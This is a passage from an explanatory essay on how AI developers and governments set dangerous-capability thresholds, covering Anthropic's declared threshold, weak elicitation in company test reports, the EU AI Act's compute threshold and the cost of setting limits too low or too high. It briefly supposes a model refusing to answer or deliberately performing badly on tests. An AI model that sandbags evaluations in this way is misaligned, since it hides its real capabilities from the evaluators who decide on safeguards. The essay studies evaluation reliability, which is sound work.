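Five days after METR published, Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing of November 10 that the threshold had been met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had reported in a system card that its newest public model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though this was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the declaration concerns a trend rather than a single model. But it rests on forecasts that the public can't see, and the filing doesn't name the future models or give the expected acceleration.

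Relying on forecasts is reasonable because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research that caused it is over. The immediate consequences are less clear. Anthropic's policy includes plans to record critical development work, use AI to watch for threats from staff and models, and do ambitious security research. It also lists more demanding measures for the whole industry, which the company does not commit to adopting alone. In the filing, the company adds only that it is evaluating the implications.

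### Do test reports support the safety claims?

Stein-Perlman criticizes companies for publishing results and a conclusion without explaining how one leads to the other. OpenAI reported four biology tests for its o3 model, which did well on the first and matched or clearly beat the expert baseline on the others. OpenAI concluded that its models could not yet give novices meaningful help but were close to doing so, and it did not state what result would have changed that conclusion.

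Stein-Perlman thinks the scores suggest that o3 did have dangerous abilities. The scores are consistent with that but don't establish it. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices had access to models of about the same generation, and the trial detected little benefit. OpenAI may well have been right about o3, but its published tests weren't good evidence for its conclusion.

He also gives examples of weak elicitation. On some research-engineering tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for one Claude model and 0.24 for its successor, while METR had got 0.51 from the older model. On one set of Meta's cyber tests, other researchers raised the score from 5% to 100%. When Google DeepMind recalculated a research score to allow several attempts, it rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. A low score in a company's report could therefore be several times too low, but he chose these cases because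 they were bad, so they can't show how common the problem is. Meta's conclusion that its model lacked dangerous cyber abilities turned out to be correct, though its tests couldn't support it.

Readers, not the companies, wrote the replies under the essay. One defends Anthropic's very high thresholds by arguing that tests at the time didn't require long-term memory or continuous learning, and so made models look more useful than they were. This is a reason to distrust high scores, but it doesn't show that low scores are reliable. Stein-Perlman doesn't expect the results to affect companies' decisions much in practice.

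The models he discusses are obsolete, and outside reviewers now see some of the evidence that companies don't publish. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) had access to some unpublished material and wrote two reviews of the argument, one of the report it first received and one that covers changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. According to Zinner, METR also thought that the public version of Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration. A reader with only the public version could not have made that comparison.

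### Limits set by governments

The European Union bases its initial threshold on training computation instead of a test score. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Ten thousand chips that each did 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach that total in about 29 days. Developers of such models must notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents.

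A developer can estimate its training computation before training starts, and a model can't lower the figure by refusing to answer or performing badly on purpose. But the figure measures only what went into training. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third every year, a developer could match a model that took 10²⁵ operations with about 10²⁴ two years later, well below the limit. The limit also doesn't count computation at the time of use, which greatly raised hacking scores in AISI's tests.

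Under the law, a developer whose model exceeds the computing-power threshold can argue that the model doesn't present the presumed risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting those risks, using criteria that include benchmark results and numbers of users. Computing power is therefore a first filter, and ratings can be used to correct its results in either direction.

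The United States has no comparable threshold in federal law. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, while government testers such as CAISI publish assessments of individual models. The government also planned a classified process for benchmarking models, due in August 2026. Secrecy makes test answers less likely to leak, but it also hides the pass marks and any errors. Outsiders could not tell whether a favourable result meant that a model lacked a dangerous capability or that the testers had failed to elicit it.

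### Too low or too high

A lower limit catches more of the dangerous models but also restricts more of the harmless ones, including some that defenders need. The right limit depends on what each kind of error costs. Suppose restricting a harmless model costs $50 million, and releasing a dangerous one without restrictions costs $2 billion. If the restrictions would prevent all of the damage, they are worth imposing whenever the chance that a model is dangerous exceeds 50 / (50 + 2,000), or about 2.4%. In the earlier table, that chance is only 0.8% for a model that failed the easy test with strong elicitation. It is 10% for one that failed with weak elicitation and 15% for one that failed only the hard test, so a low score of either kind isn't enough to justify unrestricted release.

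Developers may weigh the costs differently, because they lose the sales while other people suffer most of the damage. A developer that counted only a tenth of the $2 billion would set its limit at 20% and release the model after any of the three failures. This is a good reason to let someone other than the developer set the limit. A regulator could also define the limit by expected damage, but the limit would then depend on the uncertain expert estimates behind that figure.

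A limit also has to be low enough to leave time to prepare. If new security takes nine months to build and the best models gain 14 index points a year, the limit should be about 10.5 points below the level at which the security becomes necessary. If progress doubles in speed, the gap has to grow to 21 points, and the limit will apply to many more harmless models. A developer might not notice the acceleration in time. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that it has in the past recognised a significant acceleration only after it had happened.
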